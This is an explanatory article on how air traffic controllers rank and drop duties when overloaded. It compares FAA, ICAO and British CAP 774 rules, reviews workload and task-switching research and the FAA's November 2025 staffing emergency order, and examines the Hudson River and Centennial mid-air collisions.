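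In paragraph 2-1-3, on procedural preference, workload affects how a controller does a job, not whether it gets done. When workload, communications and equipment permit, controllers should prefer automation to manual procedures, and radar separation to other methods where it gives an operational advantage. The FAA also prefers "closed loop" clearances, which include the point where the aircraft rejoins its route, to "open loop" ones, such as a heading with no stated end. A busy controller may give only the heading because it is quicker to issue, but must then make another call to send the aircraft back to its route, and must keep it separated throughout.

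### One minute on a busy frequency

In an invented example, a controller has 60 seconds of radio time, but the calls due, including the pilots' replies, would take 89 seconds.

| Call | Seconds | Standing under the FAA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| One safety alert | 10 | First priority |
| Three separation instructions | 30 | First priority |
| Two traffic advisories | 24 | Additional service, and an instruction in 2-1-21 |
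| One weather request | 15 | Separate duty in 2-1-2, and an additional service in the glossary |
| One direct-route request | 10 | Needs an answer, not approval |
| **Total** | **89** | |

The alert and the separation instructions come before everything else, in order of urgency, and take 40 seconds. That leaves 20 seconds for the other four calls, which need 49 seconds in total. The controller can make any one of them but not two, because even the shortest pair, an advisory and the direct route, would take 22 seconds.

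In those 20 seconds, the rules also require the controller to answer both pilots who made requests, and each "stand by" takes about two seconds. That leaves 16 seconds, enough for one 12-second advisory. If no other work needs the time, the controller must give one advisory, because the work situation permits it. The controller does not have to give anyone on the frequency a reason for omitting the other one.

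The order of the calls matters as much as the total time they take. Suppose the pilot with the weather question calls first and the controller answers in full. The alert and the separation instructions still fit into the minute, finishing at 55 seconds, but the pilot in danger hears the alert 15 seconds late. The FAA requires the controller to issue the alert immediately on becoming aware of the danger, so issuing it later in the minute does not meet the requirement.

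The controller has to judge which of the two advisories to give first. If one pair of aircraft will pass in 50 seconds and the other in three minutes, the controller should call the first pair now and the other later. If both will pass within the minute, the controller has to compare how close each pair will come, whether either pilot already has the traffic in sight, and perhaps which pilot is more likely to spot it.

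The weather request could also come ahead of both advisories. A pilot asking about a storm directly ahead may need the answer more than either pair of aircraft needs an advisory, while a pilot who wants the wind at an airport an hour away can wait. The FAA tells the controller to judge by the situation at hand.

A controller can sometimes save time by combining two advisories into one call. In a sample transmission from the FAA's *5-1-4. Merging Target Procedures*, the controller addresses two airliners at once, giving each the other's position at twelve o'clock. If the two advisories in the example are for a pair of aircraft meeting head-on, one call of about 14 seconds could replace both. With the two "stand by" replies, the controller would use 58 of the 60 seconds and still give both advisories.

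That works only when the same description suits both pilots. Otherwise the second advisory has to wait until the next minute, along with the weather and the direct route. By then the controller may have new calls to make, and the two aircraft may already have passed each other.

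## International and British rules: control before information, and telling the pilot

The FAA ranks a controller's duties, while ICAO ranks whole services. In Annex 11, ICAO divides the work of air traffic units into three services. Under the control service, controllers prevent collisions between the aircraft they control and keep traffic moving. Under the flight information service, they give pilots advice and information useful for safe flight, such as weather reports and traffic information (the ICAO and British name for a traffic advisory). Under the alerting service, they notify rescuers when an aircraft may be in trouble. One controller may have to provide all three to the same pilot, so ICAO needs a rule for when there isn't time for everything.

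### Control before information

That rule is paragraph 4.1.2 of ICAO's *Annex 11* (2018). Where one unit provides both air traffic control and flight information, control "shall have precedence" over information "whenever the provision of air traffic control service so requires". This is a standard, so a state that does otherwise must notify ICAO.

The closing words make the precedence conditional. Paragraph 4.1.1 requires units to give flight information to all aircraft that it is likely to affect and that they control or otherwise know about, so a controller with time for both services must provide both. In a note to 4.1.2, ICAO recognizes that pilots who are landing, taking off or climbing may need essential information "without delay". For example, a pilot about to land on a runway that has just iced over needs to know before touching down, even if the controller has a clearance to issue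 to someone else. ICAO leaves the controller to decide which call to make first.

The latest revision of the annex, Amendment 55, applies from 26 November 2026 and leaves the rule unchanged. CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 55 to Annex 11* (2026), a notice from Fiji's aviation regulator, lists the changes. ICAO removed outdated references to clearances from units further along a route and revised some definitions of navigation terms, but did not change chapter 4. Fiji copies the annex into its own rules, and paragraph 4.1.2 and its note in CAAF's *Air Traffic Services* (2026) have the same wording as in ICAO's 2018 edition.

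The European Union brought Annex 11's flight information service into law through Regulation 923/2012, the Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA), which binds people in every member state without further national legislation. Britain kept the regulation, with amendments, when it left the EU, according to *UK Flight Information Services* (2021), the Civil Aviation Authority rulebook known as CAP 774.

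Read literally, 4.1.2 gives precedence to the whole control service, including clearances that only keep traffic moving. A controller could cite it to justify clearing an airliner to climb before telling a VFR pilot about a nearby aircraft. A critic could reply that a climb clearance that can wait ten seconds doesn't "require" precedence. The FAA avoids most of this argument by putting only separation and safety alerts in its top tier.

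The priority of a call about traffic can also depend on the airspace. Under chapter 3 of the annex, as CAAF reproduces it, IFR flights receive the control service in Classes A to E, but VFR flights receive it only in Classes B to D. The Cessna in the earlier example is flying VFR in Class E, so telling the turboprop's pilot about it counts as flight information and ranks below control. In Class D, both pilots would receive the control service, which includes "information for the purpose of preventing collision between aircraft under its control", so the same call would arguably be part of control.

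ICAO also qualifies the duties to provide information. Units must give pilots in Class C to G airspace information about collision hazards, but ICAO notes that they "cannot assume responsibility for its issuance at all times" or for its accuracy. Units must also give VFR pilots any "available" information on traffic and weather likely to make visual flight impracticable along the route. Over water, they must describe nearby ships only when a pilot asks, and only "in so far as practicable". ICAO recommends passing on special air-reports, in which pilots describe hazards such as severe turbulence, "as soon as practicable". A busy controller can't tell from these phrases whether weather or traffic information should go first.

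### No single list of duties

Neither Annex 11 nor PANS-ATM has a heading for the priority of a controller's duties, and 4.1.2 is the closest ICAO equivalent to the FAA's paragraph 2-1-2. PANS-ATM does have a section on priority, but it ranks arriving and departing aircraft rather than duties. Traffic information, weather and emergencies are in separate chapters.

Some of the order of priority follows from paragraph 4.1.2. Responding to a conflict alert between two controlled aircraft is part of preventing collisions, so it belongs to the control service and goes ahead of flight information. The paragraph does not settle where a terrain warning ranks, because ICAO's aims for the control service do not include preventing collisions with terrain. ICAO only recommends that radar displays provide conflict alerts and minimum-altitude warnings, but Fiji has made them mandatory.

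In PANS-ATM, ICAO does set a detailed order of work for the precision radar approach, in which a controller talks a pilot down towards the runway by radio. The controller should have no other duties during the approach. On final approach, the pilot stops acknowledging calls and the controller should not pause for more than five seconds. Even with these measures there is too much to say, so ICAO puts guidance on direction and height ahead of the distance left to fly. A pilot can still land if the distance comes late, but may not be able to after drifting off the centre line or below the correct path.

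When controllers are overloaded or equipment fails, ICAO relies more on reducing traffic. If the radar fails, the controller must separate aircraft by other means and, if necessary, limit how many may enter the area. If the radio fails completely and the controller has no other channel, neighbouring controllers hold or reroute flights outside the area until normal service resumes.

ICAO also saves controllers time by moving routine information off their frequency. Under Annex 11, airports that need to reduce radio traffic must broadcast a continuous recording of the weather, the runway in use and similar details. Once a pilot confirms having heard the current recording, the controller need not repeat any of it except the altimeter setting.

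When a unit can't accept more traffic, ICAO requires it to tell neighbouring units and the flow managers, who regulate how much traffic enters busy airspace. Crews heading for the area must also be told what delays or restrictions to expect. Chapter 4 has no similar requirement to tell pilots that they will get less information.

### Britain's levels of service

The CAA wrote CAP 774 mainly for Class G airspace, where pilots need not talk to anyone and controllers cannot predict how much traffic they will have. Since 2009, pilots who want help there have chosen from four named services.

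| Service | Who may have it | What the controller provides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | IFR and VFR pilots | General information, with no duty to monitor the flight |
| Traffic | IFR and VFR pilots | Basic Service, plus information on specific aircraft seen on radar |
| Deconfliction | IFR pilots | Basic Service, plus traffic information with headings or levels aimed at keeping a set distance from other aircraft |
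| Procedural | IFR pilots | Basic Service, plus instructions that keep participating aircraft apart without the need for radar |

Pilots remain responsible for avoiding collisions under all four services. VFR pilots in Class E may receive the Basic or Traffic Service. Flight information service officers, who are not controllers, may provide only the Basic Service. The CAA's leaflet for pilots, *UK Flight Information Services* (2016), warns that a single officer may be covering the whole London region.

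The pilot asks for a service, and once the controller agrees and the pilot acknowledges, both must keep to its definition. The controller should not add parts of another service. The CAA reasons that pilots would come to expect the extras and might later ask for a service too limited for the weather or the flight. American pilots have no such definition, and those who have received several traffic advisories when the controller was quiet may expect them when the controller is busy.

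Suppose the turboprop and the Cessna meet in British Class G airspace, with both pilots talking to the same controller. If the turboprop's pilot has chosen a Traffic Service, the controller must tell the pilot about relevant traffic, which normally means an aircraft expected to pass within three miles and 3,000 feet. The Cessna is expected to pass well within those limits. The controller should aim to make the call before the aircraft are five miles apart. At their closing speed of about 230 knots, they go from six miles apart to five in about 16 seconds.

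Under a Deconfliction Service, the controller would also aim to keep the two aircraft three miles or 1,000 feet apart. Stopping the turboprop's descent at 5,500 feet would achieve this, but the turboprop will reach that height in 30 seconds. If the controller were neither serving the other aircraft nor coordinating it with another unit, the target would be five miles or 3,000 feet. The turboprop's pilot may decline the controller's advice, but must tell the controller and take over the task of avoiding the other aircraft.

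### Telling the pilot that the service has shrunk

British controllers must make "all reasonable endeavours" to provide the service a pilot requests. Under paragraph 1.5 of CAP 774, though, workload and limited resources may force them to reduce traffic information or deconfliction advice, or to offer a different service. Under paragraph 3.5, controllers providing a Traffic Service must pass traffic information, but heavy workload or a busy frequency may delay or reduce it. The British text is easier to follow than the FAA's because it states the condition next to the duty.

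The CAA's paragraph 1.11 goes further than the FAA or ICAO rules. Controllers "shall" tell the pilot about a reduction in traffic information, the reason for it and its probable duration, and "shall" marks a mandatory instruction in the rulebook. The CAA then concedes that "it may not always be possible to provide these warnings in a timely fashion".

The CAA's leaflet gives "reduced traffic information due radar coverage" as an example of what a pilot might hear. The CAA suggests that the pilot then look out differently, or change route or height to keep further from the problem area. A pilot who doesn't know that help has been reduced has less reason to take these sensible precautions. A pilot descending towards cloud, for example, might level off above it until the ten minutes are up.

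The notice is especially useful because pilots can't reliably judge a controller's workload by listening. The CAA points out that high workload may not be apparent from the amount of radio talk and does not always come with heavy traffic. A controller negotiating by telephone with a neighbouring unit may be fully occupied while the frequency is silent.

Telling pilots that a service is being reduced takes time that an overloaded controller is short of. If fifteen pilots each need a five-second warning, the calls take 75 seconds of radio time, not counting readbacks. A controller who waits until the overload arrives will probably have to choose between warning pilots of the reduction and warning them of traffic. The controller can avoid this by giving notice a few minutes early, but only if the overload is foreseeable. The CAA's concession therefore covers the sudden peaks in which pilots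 most need to know about the reduction.

A service can also provide much less than usual under the same name. In crowded airspace, controllers may provide a Deconfliction Service even when they think they are unlikely to achieve the distances between aircraft that it aims for. They should then tell the pilot to expect reduced information and advice. Otherwise, a pilot in cloud would reasonably expect more protection than the controller could give.

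The CAA does not require controllers to announce that full service has resumed. Telling the pilot the probable duration of the reduction partly makes up for this, but the duration is only an estimate. Suppose a controller warns of ten minutes of reduced traffic information. If the controller catches up after five, the pilot keeps a closer lookout than necessary for another five minutes, which does little harm. If the overload lasts twenty minutes, the pilot may relax halfway through it. Under paragraph 1.11, the controller should arguably give a second notice at that point, since the reduction has outlasted its announced duration, but the CAA doesn't say this explicitly.

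The notice may also matter in court. According to CAP 774's guidance on the duty of care, a court judging whether a controller took reasonable care is likely to be heavily influenced by whether the controller followed published procedures. Lawyers for the CAA, the Ministry of Defence, the airport operators' association and NATS, the main British air traffic company, helped to develop this guidance. A controller who had time to announce a reduction and did not would have a weaker defence. The CAA also expects reductions to be "in response to justifiable limitations", whether a controller makes them on the spot or an employer plans them in advance.

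### The warning that workload does not remove

Pilots on a Basic Service should not expect traffic information, and the controller need not watch them on radar. Under paragraph 2.8, however, a controller or information officer must warn the pilot if they consider that "a definite risk of collision exists". The CAA does not make this duty depend on workload. It amended the provisions on collision warnings in February 2015 to comply with the European rules of the air.

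Like the American safety alert, the warning depends on what the controller has noticed. But the FAA requires controllers to remain vigilant, while the CAA tells controllers providing a Basic Service that they have no duty to monitor the flight. If the Cessna's pilot is receiving a Basic Service and the controller never looks at that part of the screen, the controller has not broken paragraph 2.8. A "definite risk of collision" also sounds like a higher threshold than the FAA's unsafe proximity, although both leave the judgment to the controller.

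### Three designs compared

The British rules here cover flight outside controlled airspace, where controllers owe pilots much less than they owe an airliner on an airway. They are therefore most comparable to the American rules for VFR pilots in Class E, who also depend largely on seeing other aircraft.

| | United States | ICAO Annex 11 | Britain, CAP 774 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is protected** | Separation and safety alerts | The control service, where it needs precedence | Warnings of a definite collision risk |
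| **Who decides** | The controller judges what is possible | The unit providing both services | The pilot chooses a service; the controller judges how much of it is possible |
| **Whether the pilot is told** | No general duty, and no reason owed | No duty in the chapter on flight information | Yes, with the reason and probable duration, though perhaps late |
| **How the service is restored** | The duty returns when workload permits, with no announcement | No procedure in that chapter | The pilot has an estimated end, but no announcement is required |

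The British pilot gets the most useful information about the service itself. A pilot who is receiving a Traffic Service and has not been told that it is reduced has better reason than an American pilot to think the controller is still watching, though that may be wrong in the first minutes of an overload.

In return, the American design gives stronger protection through its first-priority duties. A notice of reduced service gives pilots a chance to protect themselves but doesn't keep aircraft apart, so it helps a pilot in clear air much more than one in cloud who can't see the other aircraft.

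### Changes to the British services

The CAA and the Military Aviation Authority reviewed parts of CAP 774 and put amendments out for consultation in February 2014. The government's web page for the consultation, *UK flight information services* (2014), still lists the feedback as being analysed, but on 17 April the CAA (2014) announced that it had published its response to the comments and would bring the amended text into effect on 24 July.

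The main result was that VFR pilots could no longer have a Deconfliction or Procedural Service, so the highest service the Cessna's pilot could ask for was a Traffic Service. The CAA also made what it called a significant change to its guidance on traffic information under a Basic Service, added text on the duty of care, and stressed that a Traffic Service does not include deconfliction. The duty to announce reductions isn't in its list of changes.

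Ten years later, the CAA asked whether Britain should keep its own services at all. In February 2024, its *ICAO FIS Implementation Call for Input* invited views on moving closer to ICAO's flight information service, and the CAA published its analysis of the replies in July. In the questionnaire, which AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reproduced for its members, the CAA described its ambition as replacing the British services. Draft procedures and a formal consultation were still to come.

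Of the respondents, 88% supported the proposal's intent, and 62% of those who knew and used CAP 774 felt that it met their needs. A pilot could hold both views, being content with the British services but preferring one that foreign pilots would recognize. The CAA accepted that the British position was complex and differed from that of other states. Some respondents wanted a hybrid of the French, American and, in particular, German systems. If the CAA adopts a service modelled on chapter 4 of Annex 11, it will have to decide whether to keep the duty in paragraph 1.11, because ICAO's chapter has no equivalent.

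## What controllers and facilities drop when they are busy

The FAA and the CAA both let controllers judge how much help they have time to give, so the help a pilot loses in a busy hour depends on how controllers behave in practice. Some of the evidence comes from interviews with 100 American controllers at 20 facilities, which D'Arcy and Della Rocco reported in *Air Traffic Control Specialist Decision Making and Strategic Planning* (2001). By the count in their appendix, 68 of the controllers worked in en route centres and 32 in towers or approach control. The group had an average of 17.6 years of experience.

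Each interview took about 45 minutes and had 26 questions, most of them open, and the researchers grouped similar answers afterwards. A controller who didn't mention a habit may still have it, so the counts below don't show what share of controllers have each habit, and a low count is only weak evidence that a habit is rare.

### What controllers say they do under pressure

One question was how very high workload influences decisions about separation and planning. The controllers gave more than 50 different answers, including these.

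| Answer | Controllers who gave it |
|---|---|
| Become more conservative | 32 |
| Do everything faster | 21 |
| Act early instead of waiting to see | 19 |
| Use standard procedures and routes | 11 |
| Leave more room between aircraft | 9 |
| Offer less service | 8 |
| Do less planning | 8 |
| Leave less room between aircraft | 5 |

Most of these answers match the FAA's ranking. Controllers say they guard separation more carefully when they are busy, and some say they give less service to do so. The exceptions are the five who run aircraft closer together and perhaps the eight who plan less, since they may find conflicts later.

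Six controllers also mentioned offering less service to cope with fatigue, and four said they offer more when they are bored. Offering more out of boredom is odd under the FAA's rules, because a controller with time to spare should already be giving every additional service that is due. The extra services may be favors that the rules don't require. One controller, for example, kept busy by offering direct routes and asking pilots for weather reports. Direct routes are optional, but the FAA has since listed asking for weather reports among a controller's duties.

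Sixty-six controllers said they grant pilots' requests as often as possible, and five said they rarely do. Asked when they refuse, 29 mentioned too much extra workload and 29 mentioned trouble for other controllers or sectors (some may have given both answers). Twenty-two mentioned the effect on other aircraft. A refusal is therefore not a reliable sign that the controller is overloaded.

Some controllers also forward a request to the next controller or tell the pilot to ask again in the next sector. Others ask the pilot to remind them later, so they don't have to remember it themselves. This works for requests because the pilot knows what is missing, but a pilot who wasn't given a traffic advisory usually doesn't know there was one to ask about.

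Direct routes are hard to place in an order of dropped services because controllers differ on whether they add work. Some controllers offer them only when they are not too busy, and complain that direct flights are harder to predict and need more coordination with other sectors. Others find that a direct route reduces their work by taking an aircraft out of the main flow. One controller said that when he was very busy he sometimes offered a direct route before the pilot asked, to lower his workload. A count of direct routes at different traffic levels would therefore be hard to interpret, because a busy controller may have reasons to give more of them or fewer.

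### What the interviews cannot show

None of the 26 questions was about traffic advisories. The eight controllers who said they offer less service may have meant advisories, weather reports, direct routes or something else, so the survey doesn't show which service they drop first.

The interviews are also better at finding deliberate omissions than accidental ones. A controller can remember telling a pilot "unable", but is less likely to remember an advisory that never came to mind. Some of the most important losses under load may be accidental. For example, 24 controllers said that their workload determined how much they knew about neighbouring sectors, and the busier they were, the less they noticed there. The first-priority duty to act on danger to another controller's aircraft depends on this awareness, so controllers become less able to fulfil it as traffic builds up, without anyone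 deciding to drop it.

Researchers can avoid some memory errors by studying controllers while they work. For *Investigating Sources of Mental Workload* (2007), Sanderson, Mooij and Neal had 21 professional controllers work three 30-minute sessions in an Australian simulator. The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10 every two minutes, then watched a video of each session and explained their ratings.

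A calculated measure of task load predicted 38% of the variance in the ratings. Refitting the factors in the calculation to match the ratings as closely as possible raised this only to 40%. The controllers explained their ratings more by the traffic they were expecting than by the traffic already on the frequency. A controller may therefore feel busy, and stop offering help, several minutes before the frequency fills up.

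These measurements are of workload, not dropped tasks, and the ratings are controllers' own reports. They do suggest that the number of aircraft in a sector is a poor predictor of what a controller will leave out. *Modeling and Predicting Mental Workload in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Loft, Sanderson and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the research on en route control and proposed a model that predicts workload through the way controllers manage it. This makes cause and effect harder to separate, because a controller may report a moderate workload only because they have already put off three requests.

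To learn the order in which controllers actually drop services, a researcher would have to use radar and radio recordings to work out which advisories were due, then compare those with the advisories controllers gave at each level of traffic. This would still involve some guesswork, because whether an advisory is due depends partly on the controller's judgment.

### Why an easy task can come before an important one

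Experiments on how people choose between competing tasks give a reason to doubt that a written ranking alone determines the order in which they do them. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) combines results from 31 experiments to model a person who has several tasks waiting and can do only one at a time. At each step, the person either continues the present task or switches to another. A waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, important or salient (hard to overlook).

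The best-supported finding is that people prefer to continue their current task. Across 25 estimates, they switched tasks about 40% of the time. In many of these experiments, researchers told participants to do two tasks equally often and in random order, so they should have switched about half the time.

People also prefer easy tasks. In 11 experiments, participants chose the easier of two tasks 63% of the time on average, give or take five percentage points. Individual experiments ranged from 45% to 73%, and the groups were small, from 10 to 72 people.

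The evidence that importance guides the choice is thinner. Wickens and colleagues found three studies:

- In a driving experiment, people whom the researchers had told to put driving first chose steering over dialling a phone about two-thirds of the time.
- In a flight simulator, a task's priority affected how long people stayed with it, but not necessarily whether they turned to it in the first place.
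- In an experiment with four competing tasks, priority had a small influence on which one people chose.

In related laboratory work, an easy and salient task won out over one that participants found more interesting and rated as more important.

A controller can face a similar choice. Suppose a pilot asks for a direct route while two aircraft on the far side of the sector are slowly converging. The request arrives by voice and takes ten seconds to answer. To deal with the converging pair, the controller has to spot them on the screen, compare their speeds and altitudes, and think of a turn that won't cause another conflict. The FAA's ranking puts the pair first, but the request is easier to notice and to handle. A controller who is already issuing ordinary clearances by radio may also find it natural to answer one more call before looking across the screen.

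Conflict alert partly remedies this by drawing attention to the converging pair. But of the 100 controllers D'Arcy and Della Rocco described, 26 complained about the tool. Their complaints included that it was wrong more often than right, and that it usually went off too late, when separation was already lost. A controller who has heard many false alarms may be slower to look.

Wickens and colleagues measured choices directly, so their results don't depend on people's memory of what they did. However, most participants were not controllers, and many of the experiments did not involve true overload, so the results may not fully apply to controllers. Controllers also train for years on one kind of work. Wickens and colleagues cite research on where people look, which shows that experts come closer than less skilled people to the best way of dividing their attention. Training may therefore lead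 controllers to give priority more weight than the participants did. But trained controllers can still neglect urgent tasks. The same paper mentions an accident in which an overloaded controller forgot to move a waiting aircraft off an active runway.

The model is also still being tested. *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016) set out to validate it and added the prediction that people are less likely to leave a difficult task once they have begun it. If that holds for controllers, one working on a complicated rerouting may be slow to notice a simple emergency. A later review, *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)* (Wickens and Gutzwiller, 2017), reported growing support for the model but also new uncertainties.

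Together, the interviews and experiments suggest that controllers follow the FAA's ranking when they choose deliberately, but may depart from it when an easy call takes their attention before they have compared it with anything else. This is an inference, because the interviews collected controllers' accounts of their work rather than observations of it, and the participants in the experiments weren't controllers.

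### Stopping work before it reaches the controller

If easy, audible calls take controllers' attention away from harder work, a facility can keep some of those calls off the frequency so that controllers don't have to choose between the two.

Practice approaches are an obvious candidate to drop. In a practice approach, a pilot who is training flies an instrument procedure towards a runway, often in clear weather, and may then climb away and ask for another. Suppose two training aircraft each fly five approaches an hour, and each approach takes six ten-second calls. Together they use ten minutes of radio time an hour. If the supervisor decides at the start of a short-staffed shift that the facility won't accept practice approaches, the controller can answer each request with "unable" in a few seconds. If the supervisor also telephones the local flying schools, many pilots won't ask.

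The supervisor could apply the same method to VFR pilots who want traffic advisories on a cross-country flight, or to a parachute club that wants a controller to watch for aircraft near its drop zone. The supervisor can make these decisions before the rush begins, apply them equally to every pilot, and give people on the ground time to change their plans.

A facility-wide limit is less precise than a controller's judgment. If traffic falls for twenty minutes mid-shift, a controller with three aircraft could easily handle a practice approach. Refusing traffic advisories all afternoon because of a morning decision could also conflict with paragraph 2-1-1 of the FAA's order when traffic is light.

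Supervisors can add controllers instead of removing work, but the timing is hard to get right. D'Arcy and Della Rocco found that controllers often associated asking for help with a large number of flight strips (the paper slips that represent each aircraft) or with bad weather and heavy traffic. Fifteen said controllers prefer not to ask because it looks like weakness, and 16 said they must learn to ask before it is too late. A radar controller has to brief a colleague who comes to help, and may have no time to do so after waiting until the sector is overloaded. Three controllers said sometimes nobody was available to help.

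A supervisor's traffic forecast therefore matters as much as a controller's request. Supervisors often combine positions so that staff can take longer or more frequent breaks, which risks leaving too few people at work if traffic suddenly rises. The Washington tower had combined positions on the night of the January 2025 collision.

### The emergency order of November 2025

The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) applied limits of this kind across the country from 7 November. The government had shut down, and controllers had been working without pay since 3 October. The FAA said that unpredictable staff shortages were causing fatigue, and that voluntary safety reports from October showed concern about the system's performance.

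In one part of the order, the FAA listed eight services that its own facilities could decline to provide when they did not have adequate staff:

- the radar traffic information service, through which pilots receive traffic advisories;
- radar assistance to VFR aircraft;
- terminal radar services for VFR aircraft, which pilots use near airports;
- operations in the VFR traffic pattern, the circuit that pilots fly around a runway;
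- practice approaches by VFR aircraft;
- flight checks to bring equipment and approach procedures back into use;
- services to parachute operations;
- services to "certain special or unusual operations".

Although the FAA headed this part "Termination of ATC Service Due to Staffing Levels", it only permitted facilities to stop, writing that they "may elect not to provide" the services. It did not rank the eight services or define adequate staffing. It also didn't require facilities to announce what they had dropped, so a pilot might learn of a refusal only by calling. The FAA also let managers leave military training airspace inactive if it lay in the area of a short-staffed facility.

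Five of the eight services are mainly for VFR pilots, who can generally fly without them. The FAA left safety alerts and the separation of IFR aircraft off the list, so the order largely follows the ranking in paragraph 2-1-2. It may depart from that ranking for the terminal radar services, which include separation for VFR aircraft in a TRSA. A controller may not drop that separation because of workload, but a facility that declines the whole service never takes on the duty.

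Flight checks differ from the other services because declining them can create work later. If a facility puts off the check that would return an instrument approach to service, pilots must use another procedure in the meantime, which could slow arrivals on a cloudy day.

Another part of the order required airlines to cut their scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 busy airports, in steps that were to reach 10%. The FAA eased the cuts before they got that far. Its *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) set the figure at 6%, and its *November 14 Addendum* (2025) lowered it to 3%.

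| From | Cut planned on 7 November | Cut actually required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% |
| 17 November | 10% | None |

The replacement order kept the list of eight services unchanged. It also barred most private flights and unscheduled charters from 12 of the 40 airports, with exceptions for aircraft based there, helicopters, and flights such as medical and firefighting missions. Both orders confined commercial space launches and re-entries to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. According to General Aviation News' *FAA ends flight restrictions* (2025), the FAA ended the restrictions on 17 November.

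### Dropping a service and reducing the traffic

When a facility drops a service, the aircraft usually keeps flying. Suppose a short-staffed facility refuses radar service to the Cessna from the earlier example while the turboprop is still descending towards it. The controller can warn the turboprop's pilot or stop the descent, but probably can't speak to the Cessna's pilot, who has no reason to be on the frequency. Although the FAA left safety alerts off its list, a pilot the facility has turned away is less likely to hear one.

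Cutting flights reduces the work of separating aircraft. The sector in the first section had fifteen aircraft and needed 150 seconds of talk for every 120 available. The controller could bring this down to 120 by dropping services until the average exchange took eight seconds instead of ten. Cutting the traffic to twelve aircraft would also bring it down to 120. A 10% cut, the most that the FAA planned, would still leave 135 seconds of talk.

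The two methods affect the risk of collision differently. Fifteen aircraft make 105 possible pairs and twelve make 66, so removing a fifth of the aircraft removes more than a third of the pairs that could come into conflict. Most pairs never come near each other, but the controller still has fewer to check. Dropping services leaves all 105 pairs and gives pilots less information about them.

Reducing traffic is slower and costs more than limiting optional services. In November 2025, airlines had to arrange their cuts seven days ahead at first and four days ahead later, while a facility could stop accepting practice approaches within minutes. Cancelled flights affect airlines and their passengers, while losing radar services mostly affects private pilots and flying schools. A sensible facility would probably limit optional services during a shortage that lasts an afternoon and limit traffic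 during one that lasts weeks.

The FAA's evidence that the shortage was making flying less safe came from the voluntary safety reports and its own safety data, particularly from the 40 airports. In the order that cancelled the restrictions, the FAA described a correlation between controller staffing and stress on the system. It gave no figures for this in the two November orders, and a correlation doesn't show how much either remedy helped.

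The restrictions also left better records of the cancelled flights than of the dropped services. Airlines had to send the FAA a list of their cuts every day, and large airlines risked a penalty of up to $75,000 for each flight above the limit. The FAA's orders did not require facilities to report which of the eight services they had refused, or to how many pilots.

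## Collisions after missing traffic advisories, and who judges the workload

An American controller who leaves out a traffic advisory doesn't have to record the reason or give it to the pilot, and usually nobody asks. But if two aircraft collide, investigators try to find out whether the controller had time to give the advisory, and a judge may later hear evidence on the same point.

### Reconstructing a silent decision

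By the day after a mid-air collision near Denver in May 2021, the lead investigator had interviewed both pilots and an air traffic control specialist had listened to the radio traffic, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Update* (2021). Interviews with the controllers came next.

The recordings give the time of each call to the second, so investigators can see how much of a given minute was free. Radar data show which aircraft were on the controller's screen. Staffing logs show who was working each position and who was on break, and telephone recordings can show what a controller was doing while the radio was quiet.

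Silence on the radio frequency doesn't prove that the controller was free, since scanning the screen takes time and isn't recorded. Interviews help, but by then the controller knows which two aircraft collided and has a stake in how the answers sound.

The FAA also reviews incidents in which nobody was hurt. *Approaches to Parallel Runways* (FAA, 2013) describes the agency's Risk Analysis Process, a method taken from the European agency Eurocontrol for scoring how dangerous an incident was. The FAA applied it when aircraft kept less than 66% of the required minimum separation. This threshold can miss an omitted traffic advisory, because often no minimum separation applies between two VFR aircraft.

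### The Hudson River, August 2009

On 8 August 2009, a small Piper aeroplane and a sightseeing helicopter collided over the Hudson River, and all nine people aboard died. The Piper's pilot had taken off from Teterboro, New Jersey, under VFR and had asked for traffic advisories. The helicopter pilot had not called a controller and didn't have to in that low-level airspace.

According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision Over Hudson River* (2010), the Teterboro controller's workload was light. He was handling four aircraft, including the Piper and one that was only preparing to taxi. He was also working the ground and arrival positions and acting as controller in charge, because only two of the five controllers on duty were in the tower. Two were on a scheduled break, and the supervisor had left the building on a personal errand.

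The controller told the Piper's pilot about one nearby helicopter, but not the one in the collision. At 11:50:32 he telephoned the airport's operations office about something unrelated to his work. The call lasted 2 minutes 38 seconds, and he kept giving the Piper instructions during it. At 11:52:19 he told the pilot to switch to Newark tower's frequency. His screen then showed three other aircraft over the river, all within about three miles of the Piper, and he mentioned none of them.

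The pilot read back the wrong frequency and the controller didn't correct it, so the pilot probably could not hear either tower. Meanwhile, the Newark controller was phoning Teterboro to ask for a turn that would have kept the Piper away from the river traffic. The Teterboro controller tried twice to reach the pilot and got no answer. The aircraft collided 55 seconds after the frequency change and four seconds after the personal call ended.

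The helicopter that the Piper hit first appeared on radar nine seconds after the frequency change, so it was not one of the three on the screen and no earlier advisory could have mentioned it. The NTSB concluded that advisories about those three would have made the pilot more alert to traffic over the river, and that hearing none may have led him to believe there was no other conflict. Both controllers' systems also generated 11 conflict alerts for the Piper, the last after the collision, but neither controller remembered seeing or hearing one.

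The investigators applied the FAA's rule on additional services and found that the controller had not given the required advisories, but they didn't list that omission in the probable cause. They listed the difficulty of seeing the helicopter in time and the controller's telephone call, which had distracted him from correcting the frequency and handing the Piper over sooner. The contributing factors they listed were both pilots' poor use of their cockpit traffic displays, the FAA's procedures for passing flights between towers, and its failure to provide enough vertical separation over the river.

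### Centennial Airport, May 2021

Centennial Airport, near Denver, has two parallel runways 700 feet apart. On 12 May 2021, a twin-engine Swearingen was flying straight in to the left runway while a small Cirrus was flying the traffic pattern for the right one. In the pattern, a pilot flies past the runway in the opposite direction to landing, turns towards its extended centre line (the base leg), and turns again to line up on final approach.

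The Cirrus pilot flew the base leg at about 148 knots, more than 50 knots above the recommended speed. The Cirrus then turned wide, crossed its own centre line and hit the Swearingen. The Cirrus came down under its built-in parachute, the Swearingen's pilot landed with a large piece of the fuselage missing, and nobody was hurt.

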